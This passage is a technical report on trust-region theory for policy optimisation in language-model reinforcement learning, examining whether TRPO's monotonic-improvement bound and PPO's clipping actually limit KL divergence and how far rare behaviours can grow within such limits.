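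1. With suitably shared randomness, the two policies pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step.
2. As long as they have agreed, they are in the same state. The probability that they have disagreed at least once before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$.
3. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, and the new policy differs from it by at most $\alpha$, so $|\bar A(s)| \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$. Being in a different state can therefore change the expected advantage by at most $4\alpha\varepsilon$.
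4. The error at step $t$ is at most the product of these two limits, and the discounted sum over all steps is

$$\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\big)} \le \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Since $\alpha^2$ is never more than the maximum KL, the theorem follows. The square appears because the surrogate is wrong only after the new policy acts differently from the old one twice, once to reach a different state and again in that state.

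The bound also yields an algorithm, which repeatedly picks the policy that maximises the bound's right-hand side. The right-hand side equals $J(\text{old})$ when the policy does not change, so the new policy has a return of at least $J(\text{old})$. The return therefore never falls from one policy to the next.

### What the promise covers

The theorem guarantees only that the expected return under the training reward does not fall if the surrogate gain is at least $C$ times the maximum KL.

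"Expected" means averaged over prompts, the policy's random choices and the environment's behavior. Suppose an update raises the success rate by 5 points on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 10%. The mean rises by 2.5 points, so the update is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also allows the worst response to get worse and the probability of any particular action to rise or fall.

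The theorem's bound depends on the reward only through the advantages. If the reward is a proxy for what the designers want, the guarantee applies only to the proxy and does not account for harm that the reward function fails to penalise. A similar inequality holds for any other reward or cost, but applying it requires the advantages for that quantity, as in constrained policy optimisation.

At realistic settings, almost every update fails the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an update that fails it may still be good.

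### How large the penalty is

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum KL of 0.01, the values in the TRPO experiments, and $\varepsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600 and the penalty is 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ may even understate the penalty, since single advantages could come close to 100 in such a task.

The surrogate gain is too small to offset the penalty. Because $|\bar A(s)| \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$, the gain is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 14 here. The largest possible gain exceeds the penalty only when the maximum KL is below about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly 800 times smaller than TRPO's limit. Changing $\varepsilon$ does not move this threshold, because the largest possible gain and the penalty are both proportional to $\varepsilon$.

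Some of the 396 comes from loose algebra. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" replaces $\alpha^2$ with the KL, but Pinsker's inequality allows half the KL, which reduces the penalty to 198. Also leaving out the final simplification in step 4 reduces it to about 25, which is still more than 14. Even this tighter bound can guarantee an improvement only if the maximum KL is below about 0.0002.

### What TRPO changes in practice

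Schulman and colleagues write that the theoretical coefficient makes the steps prohibitively small, and they list where the practical algorithm departs from the theory.

| In the theorem | In TRPO | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of $C$ times the KL | A fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL | A higher surrogate no longer implies a higher return |
| Maximum KL over all states | Average KL over visited states | Rarely visited states can change without limit |
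| Exact advantages | Estimates from samples | Errors in the estimates can cancel the gain |

The guarantee depends on comparing the gain with the penalty, and replacing the penalty with a fixed constraint removes that comparison. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, describes this change as absorbing the unknown constant $C$ into the learning rate. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) gives the common reading that increasing the surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the deviation is controlled. This is true only if "controlled" means that the gain exceeds the penalty.

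A longer version of the toy task shows the difference. The response has 100 tokens and still earns a reward of 1 only if it contains exactly one B. The old policy picks B with probability 0.005 at each step and succeeds 30.4% of the time. An update raises the probability to 0.02. The KL from old to new is 0.0082 in every state, within TRPO's limit of 0.01, and the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.46. The true success rate falls to 27.1%, because the new policy more often writes B twice or more. TRPO's line search would accept this step, since it checks only the KL and the surrogate on the old batch.

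The evidence for replacing the maximum KL with the average is limited. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum version on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter linear policy. It learned somewhat more slowly than the average version, and they concluded that the two constraints have similar effects. Because the test measured learning speed on a tiny problem, we can infer little from it about how a large network's policy changes in states it rarely visits.

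The theory needs only a small correction for estimated advantages. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) proves that the guarantee holds for any advantage estimator if the penalty grows with the estimator's largest error in each state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a KL of 0.01, an error as large as $\varepsilon$ can add about 14 to the penalty. This is small compared with the original penalty of 396, but it equals the largest possible surrogate gain. The correction also does not account for noise from estimating the surrogate on a finite batch.

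### Bounding the return with an average

The maximum over states is the hardest part of the theorem to use. Achiam points out that nobody can compute it when the full set of states is unknown, and that in a large state space it may be far too conservative. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* replaces it with an average, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* develops the result:

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[\bar A(s)\big] - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[\mathrm{TV}_s\big].$$

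Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the discounted distribution of states under the old policy, $\mathrm{TV}_s$ is the total variation distance between the policies in state $s$, and $\varepsilon'$ is the largest value of $|\bar A(s)|$ over all states. The key step in the proof bounds the change in the state distribution. The new policy can reach different states only by first acting differently in a state that the old policy also reaches, so the bound weights the difference in each state by how often the old policy visits that state. Pinsker's inequality then lets us replace the average total variation with $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \text{average KL}}$.

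$\varepsilon'$ still contains a maximum. If the policy changes by at most $\alpha$ in every state, then $\varepsilon' \le 2\alpha\varepsilon$ and the penalty is again proportional to $\alpha^2$. If only the average change is small, $\varepsilon'$ can be as large as $\varepsilon$, and the penalty then shrinks no faster than the distance.

From this bound, *Constrained Policy Optimization* derives a limit on how much a single trust-region step can lose:

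$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The paper argues that this result justifies the average-KL trust region, which had previously been a heuristic. Unlike the original theorem, the result applies to the constraint that TRPO uses. But it only limits how much performance can fall and does not guarantee improvement. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon' = 1$, it allows a loss of 1,400 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

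Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this approach in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, where they prove that no function of the average KL can bound the maximum KL. In their proof, the policies differ in only one context, which occurs with probability $p$ and has a KL of 1 nat. The expected KL of a whole response is then $p$, but the maximum KL is 1 nat however small $p$ is.

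Both results are correct because they limit different things. Suppose the old policy always refuses a request in that context and the new one refuses 37% of the time, which gives a KL of 1 nat from old to new. If the context occurs once in a million responses, the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by less than a millionth, even though the model has gone from never complying in that context to complying 63% of the time. A small average KL limits the change in average reward but not the change in behaviour in any one context.

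The maximum KL can also be large before training has changed anything. Li and colleagues report that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding error can send a token to a different sub-network. In their example, a token's probability is 0.9 during generation and about 0.001 during training, so the KL in that context is at least 5.9 nats.

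The paper's remedy is to discard any response in which some token's KL exceeds a threshold. As the paper acknowledges, this cannot limit the KL in contexts outside the batch. A high acceptance rate is evidence that the maximum KL over all contexts is small, and a low rate shows that it is not.

### Bounds for long responses

Language-model training usually has no discount, and at $\gamma = 1$ the constant $C$ is infinite. The bound then depends on the number of tokens $T$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical argument bounds the surrogate's error by $T(T-1)$ times the maximum per-token KL. Li and colleagues evaluate this bound for 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of $10^{-4}$, and compare it with their own tighter bounds.

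| Bound | Growth with length | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Classical, with each probability capped at 1 | $T$ | 113.8 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the text so far | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Uses the KL of the whole response | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Uses total variation throughout | $T$ | 4.1 |

The values in the last two rows need extra assumptions. The value of 8.2 assumes that the KL for the whole response is 0.01. A KL of $10^{-4}$ at each of 4,096 tokens would add up to 0.41, so the policy's probabilities must hardly change for most tokens. The value of 4.1 also assumes that the total variation distance is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

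The paper describes its method as the first to give non-vacuous guarantees of improvement for long responses. In its worked example, however, the surrogate's predicted gain would have to exceed 4 to guarantee any improvement, while the maximum reward is 1.

The error bounds are informative only when they are below 1. At 4,096 tokens, that requires a maximum KL under $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for the classical bound and under $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the $T^{3/2}$ bound. At a maximum KL of $10^{-4}$, the classical bound is below 1 for responses of up to 100 tokens and the $T^{3/2}$ bound for up to about 380.

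An error bound of 1 is still of little use for a typical update. The $T^{3/2}$ bound can certify an update with a surrogate gain of 0.01 only if the maximum KL is below $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$. By Pinsker's inequality, an update that small cannot change the success rate by more than 0.8 percentage points.

A simpler argument gives a more useful bound on the possible damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole responses. Li and colleagues use this step in an appendix. With a whole-response KL of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits the change to 0.07. Even if every token had a KL of $10^{-4}$, the limit would be 0.45. These limits are informative, unlike the bound of 1,677, but they apply to both losses and gains, so they cannot show that an update helped.

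*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the undiscounted theory from an identity that shows where the surrogate's error comes from. The exact correction for a whole response multiplies the probability ratios of all its tokens, whereas the surrogate adds up each ratio's deviation from 1. For two tokens with ratios 1.1 and 1.2, the product is 1.32, but the surrogate gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.30. Over thousands of tokens, the difference can become large. Using the full product would remove this error, but it varies so much between responses that estimates from a batch would be very noisy.

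Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward, $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation distance at any token position, and $\bar D$ the expected sum of these distances over a response. The paper proves two bounds:

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge \text{surrogate gain} - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2,$$

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge \text{surrogate gain} - 4\xi \bar D.$$

The bound with the maximum works well on short tasks. In the two-token example, its penalty is $4d^2$, twice the actual error. It guarantees improvement for every increase in B's probability up to 0.4, while the true return improves for increases up to 0.8. In the 100-token example, the penalty is about 4.5 and the surrogate gain is only 0.46, so the bound correctly does not guarantee that the harmful step is an improvement.

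Qi and colleagues recommend the average form for long responses because it avoids the factor $T^2$. But this form can never guarantee an improvement, because the definition of the surrogate limits the gain to $2\xi\bar D$, and the penalty is always twice that limit. A lemma in the same paper gives a tighter limit on losses. It shows that the total variation distance between whole responses is at most $\bar D$, so the expected reward cannot fall by more than $2\xi\bar D$.

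### Form and constants

Defenders of trust-region methods do not usually rely on these numbers. appliedAI's *Natural, Trust Region and Proximal Policy Optimization* says that rigorous analysis motivates the three algorithms, and that their practical versions involve several approximations but keep many of the desired properties in experiments. Schulman and colleagues similarly say that TRPO tends to improve steadily despite departing from the theory. On this view, the theorem justifies the form of the algorithm, which is to maximise the surrogate while staying close to the old policy.

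This defence is reasonable but limited. The theorem explains why the error shrinks faster than the gain as steps get smaller, and why longer tasks call for smaller steps. It holds for any policy class, however the network is parametrised. But it cannot be used to choose $\delta$. Experiments on simulated robots and Atari games support the value 0.01, and confidence in that value for another task has to come from experiments too. Small enough steps also work in ordinary gradient ascent, because the surrogate and the return have the same slope at the old policy.

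Classical trust-region optimisation has a safeguard that does not depend on constants. After each step, it compares the actual improvement with the predicted one, and if the ratio is too low, it rejects the step and shrinks the region. appliedAI notes that TRPO leaves out this comparison. In the 100-token example, the comparison would have shown a predicted gain of 0.46 and a measured loss of 0.03. It requires sampling enough responses from the new policy, before accepting the update, to distinguish a real loss from noise.

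## Does clipping keep PPO inside a KL trust region?

Clipping does not keep PPO inside a KL trust region. Once a sampled action's probability ratio leaves a fixed interval, clipping stops that sample from pushing the ratio further out. But it does not pull the ratio back or limit how much the probabilities of actions missing from the batch can change. In experiments on simulated robots, the average KL per update often stayed small anyway, largely because of small learning rates and few passes over each batch.

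### The clipped objective, case by case

For one sampled action with probability ratio $r$ and estimated advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

averaged over the batch. The clip function returns $r$ if it lies in the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. Here $\epsilon$ is the half-width of the interval, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with the largest advantage in the trust-region theorem. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each sample has the following effect on its own ratio:

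| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises it | Raises it | No effect |
| Negative advantage | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it |

If a token has an advantage of 0.15, its term in the objective grows from 0.15 to 0.18 as its ratio grows from 1 to 1.2. The term then stays at 0.18 however probable the token becomes, so its gradient is zero.

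The gradient remains when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction. If updates on other samples have halved the probability of a good token, its ratio is 0.5, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token's gradient pushes its probability back up. Without the minimum, that gradient would be zero and the mistake would persist. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested a version without the minimum, which failed on every simulated-robot task tried.

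### How a ratio leaves the interval

A clipped sample has no gradient to counteract other updates that move its ratio. The simplest way for the ratio to end up far outside the clipping range is a single large step. The gradient disappears only after the ratio has crossed the boundary, so one step can take it from 1.1 to 3. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that the zero gradient may then leave it there.

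Other samples from the same state can also move the ratio. Suppose the old policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and their advantages are −0.1 and 0.9. Samples of B raise its probability to 0.12, where its ratio is 1.2, and then have no further effect. Samples of A keep lowering A's probability until it reaches 0.72, where its ratio is 0.8. B then has a probability of 0.28 and a ratio of 2.8. The KL from old to new is 0.098 nats, nearly ten times the limit in the TRPO experiments, although no step has overshot a boundary.

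States share parameters, so samples from other states can also change the probability of B. Suppose raising one parameter makes both B and a good action in another state more likely, and that the other action's old probability was 0.9. Its ratio can never exceed $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, which is below the clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping never removes its gradient. That gradient keeps raising the parameter throughout training on the batch, though more weakly as the action's probability approaches 1. The same is true of any good action with an old probability above 0.83, which includes many of the tokens a language model writes.

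Momentum adds to the drift because Adam moves parameters along a running average of past gradients. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a parameter that has had a steady gradient keeps moving after the gradient drops to zero, covering a further distance equal to about nine of its earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues state the condition for this kind of drift exactly. Let $\hat L$ be the clipped objective over the whole batch. A small gradient step moves an already clipped ratio further out whenever

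$$\langle \nabla \hat L,\ \nabla r_t \rangle\, A_t > 0,$$

which means that the other samples' combined gradient points the same way as the clipped sample's own gradient would. Over a million samples from their benchmark tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

### What a bounded ratio implies about the KL

Even if clipping kept every sampled ratio inside the interval, the KL could be arbitrarily large. Wang and colleagues prove this for any state with at least three actions. Suppose the old policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only A. The new policy keeps A at 0.5 and moves almost all of C's probability to B, leaving C with a probability of one in a million. A's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL from old to new is 2.3 nats, and it grows without limit as C's new probability approaches zero.

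The problem can be more extreme when actions are drawn from a normal distribution, as they usually are in robot policies. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 1. A new policy with mean 0.763 and standard deviation 0.1 has the same density at that action, so the ratio is again 1, but the KL is 76 nats.

The constraint permits these examples, but an optimiser would not necessarily produce them. They matter because a batch rarely contains more than one action from the same state. In language-model training, for example, two responses to the same prompt are in different states after the first token where they differ.

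*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with only two actions, both of them in the batch. The old policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and their advantages are 1 and −1. Once the new probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, clipping holds both terms of the objective constant, and their total is 0.2. If the bad action's probability then falls to 0.01, the objective is still 0.2, but the KL has grown from 0.02 to 1.6 nats. At a probability of one in a million, the objective is unchanged and the KL is 6.2 nats. The ratios leave the clipping interval here, but the objective does not penalise policies for being far outside it.

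If the ratio is at least 0.8 for every action, including actions not in the batch, the KL from old to new is at most $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats. This lemma does not contradict either result, and the three-action example does not meet its condition because C's ratio is almost zero.

If every ratio also stays below 1.2, the limit is much lower. The ratios must average 1 under the old policy, since the new probabilities sum to 1. In the worst case, half of the old probability therefore has a ratio of 0.8 and half has 1.2, which gives

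$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) \le -\tfrac12 \ln(1-\epsilon^2) \approx 0.0204.$$

*EPIC* (Li and colleagues) gives the KL limit as $\epsilon^2/2 = 0.02$, a second-order approximation. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) shows that keeping every ratio within 0.2 of 1 also limits the total variation distance to 0.2. The exact limit is 0.1, because the distance is half the average of $|r-1|$.

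A true bound on the ratio would therefore be a strong constraint, because it would limit the KL in the worst state to about twice TRPO's limit. The policy could still change a lot over a long response, with the KL reaching up to about 20 nats over 1,000 tokens.

### Rare and common tokens

The formula for total variation distance also explains why clipping treats rare and common tokens so differently. Qi and colleagues point out that PPO's test, whether $|r-1|$ exceeds $\epsilon$, estimates an average over all tokens from a single one. They compare two changes (the KL values assume that all other tokens keep their relative probabilities):

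| Change in the sampled token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL, old to new | Outside 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.181 | No |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | Yes |

Clipping does not affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, even though its KL is 18 times TRPO's limit on average KL. The rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves a nineteenth as much probability and would satisfy that limit, but PPO removes the token's gradient long before its probability reaches 0.01.

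The single-token estimate is especially poor for the rare token. The true total variation distance is 0.0099. If the batch contains the rare token, the estimate, half of $|r-1|$, is 49.5, even though total variation distance cannot exceed 1. If the batch contains any other token from that state, the estimate is 0.005.

In *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed clipping range slows learning, because an action's probability can change only in proportion to its current value. If each update can multiply a probability by at most 1.2, a good action needs at least 26 updates to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. They therefore derive each action's range from a KL limit, which gives less preferred actions more room. With a limit of 0.01, an action at 0.0001 could rise to about 0.0105 in one update, compared with 0.00012 under ordinary clipping. An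 action at 0.99 could fall only to 0.969, compared with 0.792 under ordinary clipping.

Qi and colleagues found the same bias when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The tokens that clipping affected typically had probabilities below 0.15. Training was considerably faster when they turned off clipping for all tokens with probabilities below 0.1. When they removed only the lower bound for these tokens, the model learned quickly at first, but its reward later fell as the policy lost its randomness.

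### Measured ratios and KL on simulated robots

Soon after PPO appeared, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) questioned whether clipping restricts the policy. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that probability ratios leave the clipping interval in practice.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) compared standard PPO with a version that lacked its "code-level optimizations", extra features such as reward scaling. On a simulated humanoid, the largest probability ratios exceeded the clipping bound, but the mean KL between successive policies stayed well constrained (TRPO's limit in the comparison was 0.07). The mean KL changed differently over training in the two versions, although both used the same clipping rule.

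Wang and colleagues measured ratios and KL on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds for a million time steps, or 20 million on the humanoid. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, over 30% of the sampled ratios were outside the clipping interval at the end of an update on three of the tasks. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on all six, and the maximum KL grew during training. Clipping still restrained the policy. When they widened the interval to $\epsilon = 0.6$ or removed clipping, the ratios and KL became much larger and training failed on every task. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the maximum KL was up to 40 nats.

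Sun and colleagues obtained similar results on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. With the best clipping value, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a learning rate that decayed linearly to zero, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. The range widened as the number of passes over each batch increased. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* also found that standard PPO with ten passes per batch consistently broke the ratio bound, while PPO with one pass and a plain policy gradient without clipping both stayed inside it.

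In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) removed clipping from PPO but kept ten passes (320 gradient steps) per batch. Across eight MuJoCo tasks and 30 seeds, the mean KL stayed within a trust region, as it did with standard PPO. But the version without clipping used a lower learning rate (0.00008 instead of 0.0003) and earned lower rewards.

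These results are compatible if clipping and a small learning rate can partly substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues removed clipping at a learning rate of 0.0003, and training failed. Garg and colleagues removed it at about a quarter of that rate, and the mean KL stayed small. The Garg experiment does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because it also removed the limits on gradient size and on changes to the value network. Still, it shows that a small mean KL in a PPO run is not evidence that clipping kept it small.

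The same runs can also have a small mean KL and very large individual ratios. In a batch of 2,048 steps, the mean KL can be 0.01 even when the KL in one state is 20 nats. Garg and colleagues found that without clipping, the mean KL stayed within a trust region for up to 30 passes per batch, but rewards fell as the number of passes grew, and training became unstable at 30 passes.

The robot experiments used small networks and many steps per batch, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. *EPIC*, for example, used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and took eight gradient steps on each batch of 512 responses, so clipping could affect at most seven of those steps. Qi and colleagues found that a tiny learning rate does not always keep such training stable.

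### Algorithms that control the change more directly

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the clipping rule. They control different quantities, and most of them still do not impose a hard limit.

| Method | Quantity it controls | What happens above the threshold | Hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's line search | Mean KL on the batch | Shrinks or rejects the step | Yes, on the batch |
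| Early stopping | Estimated mean KL, or mean $\lvert r-1\rvert$ | Moves on to the next batch | No |
| Adaptive penalty | Mean KL on the batch | Strengthens the penalty for the next update | No |
| Rollback | Ratios of sampled actions | Reverses the sample's gradient | No |
| Truly PPO | KL in each sampled state | Adds a KL penalty | No |
| Trust region-guided clipping | Ratios, with intervals derived from a divergence | Removes the sample's gradient | No |
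| DPPO | Approximate divergence at each sampled token | Removes the token's gradient | No |
| Whole-response masking | Largest per-token KL in a response | Discards the response | No |
| GSPO | Average ratio of a response | Removes the response's gradient | No |
| EPIC | Ratio of the text so far | Removes the token's gradient | No |

OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for its teaching code, lists a default of 80 policy steps per batch. According to Sun and colleagues, the code stops earlier if the estimated KL is too high. They tested this early stopping with a threshold of 0.01. The ratios stayed well bounded, and scores on four tasks were substantially higher than with clipping alone.

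The ESPO algorithm has no clipping. It stops after any pass in which the mean of $|r-1|$ exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to an average total variation distance of 0.125. Early stopping is not a hard limit because the check comes after the parameters have changed, and the algorithm keeps the new policy even if the check fails. KL-based early stopping also relies on an average of sampled log-ratios, which is so noisy that it can be negative.

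The adaptive KL penalty in the 2017 PPO paper doubles its multiplier after an update if the KL was more than 1.5 times the target, and halves it if the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. An update that is too large is therefore kept, and the stronger penalty applies only to the next one.

Wang and colleagues write that this penalty version performs worse than clipping because the multiplier is hard to adjust across tasks. In their own results, though, it had higher average rewards than standard PPO on three of the six tasks. On the humanoid, it averaged only 3,612, compared with 6,621 for standard PPO. Sun and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty on the mean of $|r-1|$, which discourages change even when the ratios are close to 1. This penalty did significantly better than clipping on the humanoid.

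**Rollback and Truly PPO.** Wang and colleagues' rollback rule pushes the ratios of clipped samples back toward the clipping interval. It reverses each clipped sample's gradient and multiplies it by a coefficient, 0.3 on most tasks. Far fewer ratios then ended up outside the interval. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective stays inside the interval if the coefficient is infinitely large. At 0.3, gradients from other samples can still outweigh the push back.

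Truly PPO applies the same idea to the KL. If the KL in a sampled state exceeds 0.03 and the sample's own term has improved, the algorithm subtracts five times the KL. In the tests, its maximum KL was lower than PPO's. The paper also proves that Truly PPO never reduces the return, but the proof uses the maximum KL over all states and replaces the 5 with the far larger coefficient $C$ from the trust-region theorem. The proof does not cover the tested algorithm.

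**Divergence masks.** Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which keeps PPO's one-sided structure but replaces the ratio test. It removes a token's gradient only if the gradient would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two policies in that state exceeds a threshold. Computing the full divergence over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO uses approximations. The binary version groups the vocabulary into two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens. Another version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens.

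Both approximations are lower bounds on the true divergence. In the three-action example, the binary version gives zero because A's probability has not changed, while the true total variation distance is 0.2. DPPO also deliberately allows larger relative changes in the probabilities of rare tokens. With a threshold of 0.1 on total variation, a token's probability could rise a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, before the mask applied. Allowing such increases may help a model learn to reason, but the mask would also allow them for harmful actions.

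A response's probability can change a lot through many small token-level changes, each too small to trigger clipping. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more probable. The masking method described with the trust-region theorem does not add up such changes, since it discards a response only if at least one token's KL is too large.

GSPO does combine a response's token ratios, by clipping their geometric mean. In the *EPIC* experiments, the clipping interval ran from 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a response of 9,000 tokens, about the average length in some of those runs, even this narrow interval allows the probability of the whole response to fall to 0.07 times its old value or rise to 37 times. Developers have not settled on one approach. *EPIC* lists Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld among recent models trained with GSPO, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5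 among those trained with token-level clipping.

EPIC multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. Call the product $r$. The method measures its distance from 1 by

$$\phi(r) = r - 1 - \ln r,$$

which is zero at $r = 1$ and positive elsewhere. Averaged over text from the old policy, $r - 1$ is zero, so the average of $\phi$ is exactly the KL from old to new for the text so far. EPIC gives each position a budget for $\phi$ that grows with the number of tokens and is larger when the old policy found the text improbable. It converts the budget into a lower and an upper bound on $r$. If the old token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, the bounds after 1,000 tokens are about 0.25 and 5.1.

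The identity holds for the average over all possible texts, but the bounds apply only to the sampled ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *EPIC* that this kind of clipping changes incentives and is not a hard KL constraint. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The scores measure accuracy, not how far each update moved the policy.

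A hard limit on the measured KL would be easy to add to any of these methods. The algorithm could save the parameters before each step, measure the mean KL on the batch afterwards, and restore the old parameters if the KL is too high, much as TRPO's line search does. This would require evaluating the policy one extra time at every step, and it would still limit only the average KL over states in the batch.

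## How much can behaviour change within the bound, in one update and over many?

Suppose an algorithm enforces a KL limit of 0.01 nats exactly, in every state and at every update. One update can still raise the probability of an action from one in a million to about 1%, and 22 updates can make the action almost certain. The limit prevents sudden large changes in common behaviour, but it does little to stop rare behaviour from becoming more common.

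### What one update can do to a rare action

To find out what a limit permits for one action, group all the other actions together so that only two outcomes remain. By the *data-processing inequality*, grouping outcomes never increases the KL. If the action has probability $p$ under the old policy and $q$ under the new one, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}).$$

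The highest permitted $q$ is the value at which the left-hand side equals the limit. An update reaches it by lowering the probabilities of all the other actions by the same factor. For the KL from new to old, $p$ and $q$ swap places on the left. For an action with an old probability of one in a million, the highest new probabilities are:

| KL limit (nats) | Limit on KL from old to new | Limit on KL from new to old |
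|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.011% | 0.0038% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.023% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |

The KL from old to new averages over the old policy's actions, so the rare action has a weight of one in a million and its term is close to zero. Almost all of the KL comes from the slightly lower probabilities of the other actions, which contribute about $-\ln(1-q)$. With a limit of $\delta$, the rare action's probability can therefore reach about $1 - e^{-\delta}$, however small it was before, even at $p = 0$, where the action's term is exactly zero. Schulman and colleagues used this direction in TRPO, so under a TRPO constraint of 0.01 nats, the new policy could take an action about 1% of the time even if the old policy never took it.

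In the other direction, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses, the action's term is $q\ln(q/p)$. It is infinite at $p = 0$, so the constraint forbids entirely new actions. But a softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm grows slowly. An action's probability could rise from one in a trillion to 0.05% in one update of 0.01 nats.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* correctly states that TRPO's guarantee about the return holds for either direction of the KL divergence. For the one-in-a-million action, however, the direction changes the maximum permitted probability by a factor of six. A true limit of 1.2 on every probability ratio would be far stricter than a KL bound in either direction, because the action would then need 51 updates to reach 1%.

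These figures apply to a limit in each state. If it applies only to the average over states, a state that makes up 1% of the old policy's visits can have a KL of 1 nat, and the last row of the table applies there. The same inequality covers events in a whole response, such as "the agent deletes the backup at some point", if the KL is measured over the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL of 10 nats. A limit of 10 nats from old to new would let the event's probability rise from one in a million to 99.995%.

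An update can change behaviour much less than the KL limit permits. *Best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, illustrates this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL from the new policy to the original one as $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. If the response with the highest reward has a one-in-a-million probability under the original policy, best-of-1,000 returns it 0.1% of the time, although a limit of 5.9 nats would permit up to 48%. The paper warns against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise, and notes that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL limit.

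### Expected harm and repeated use

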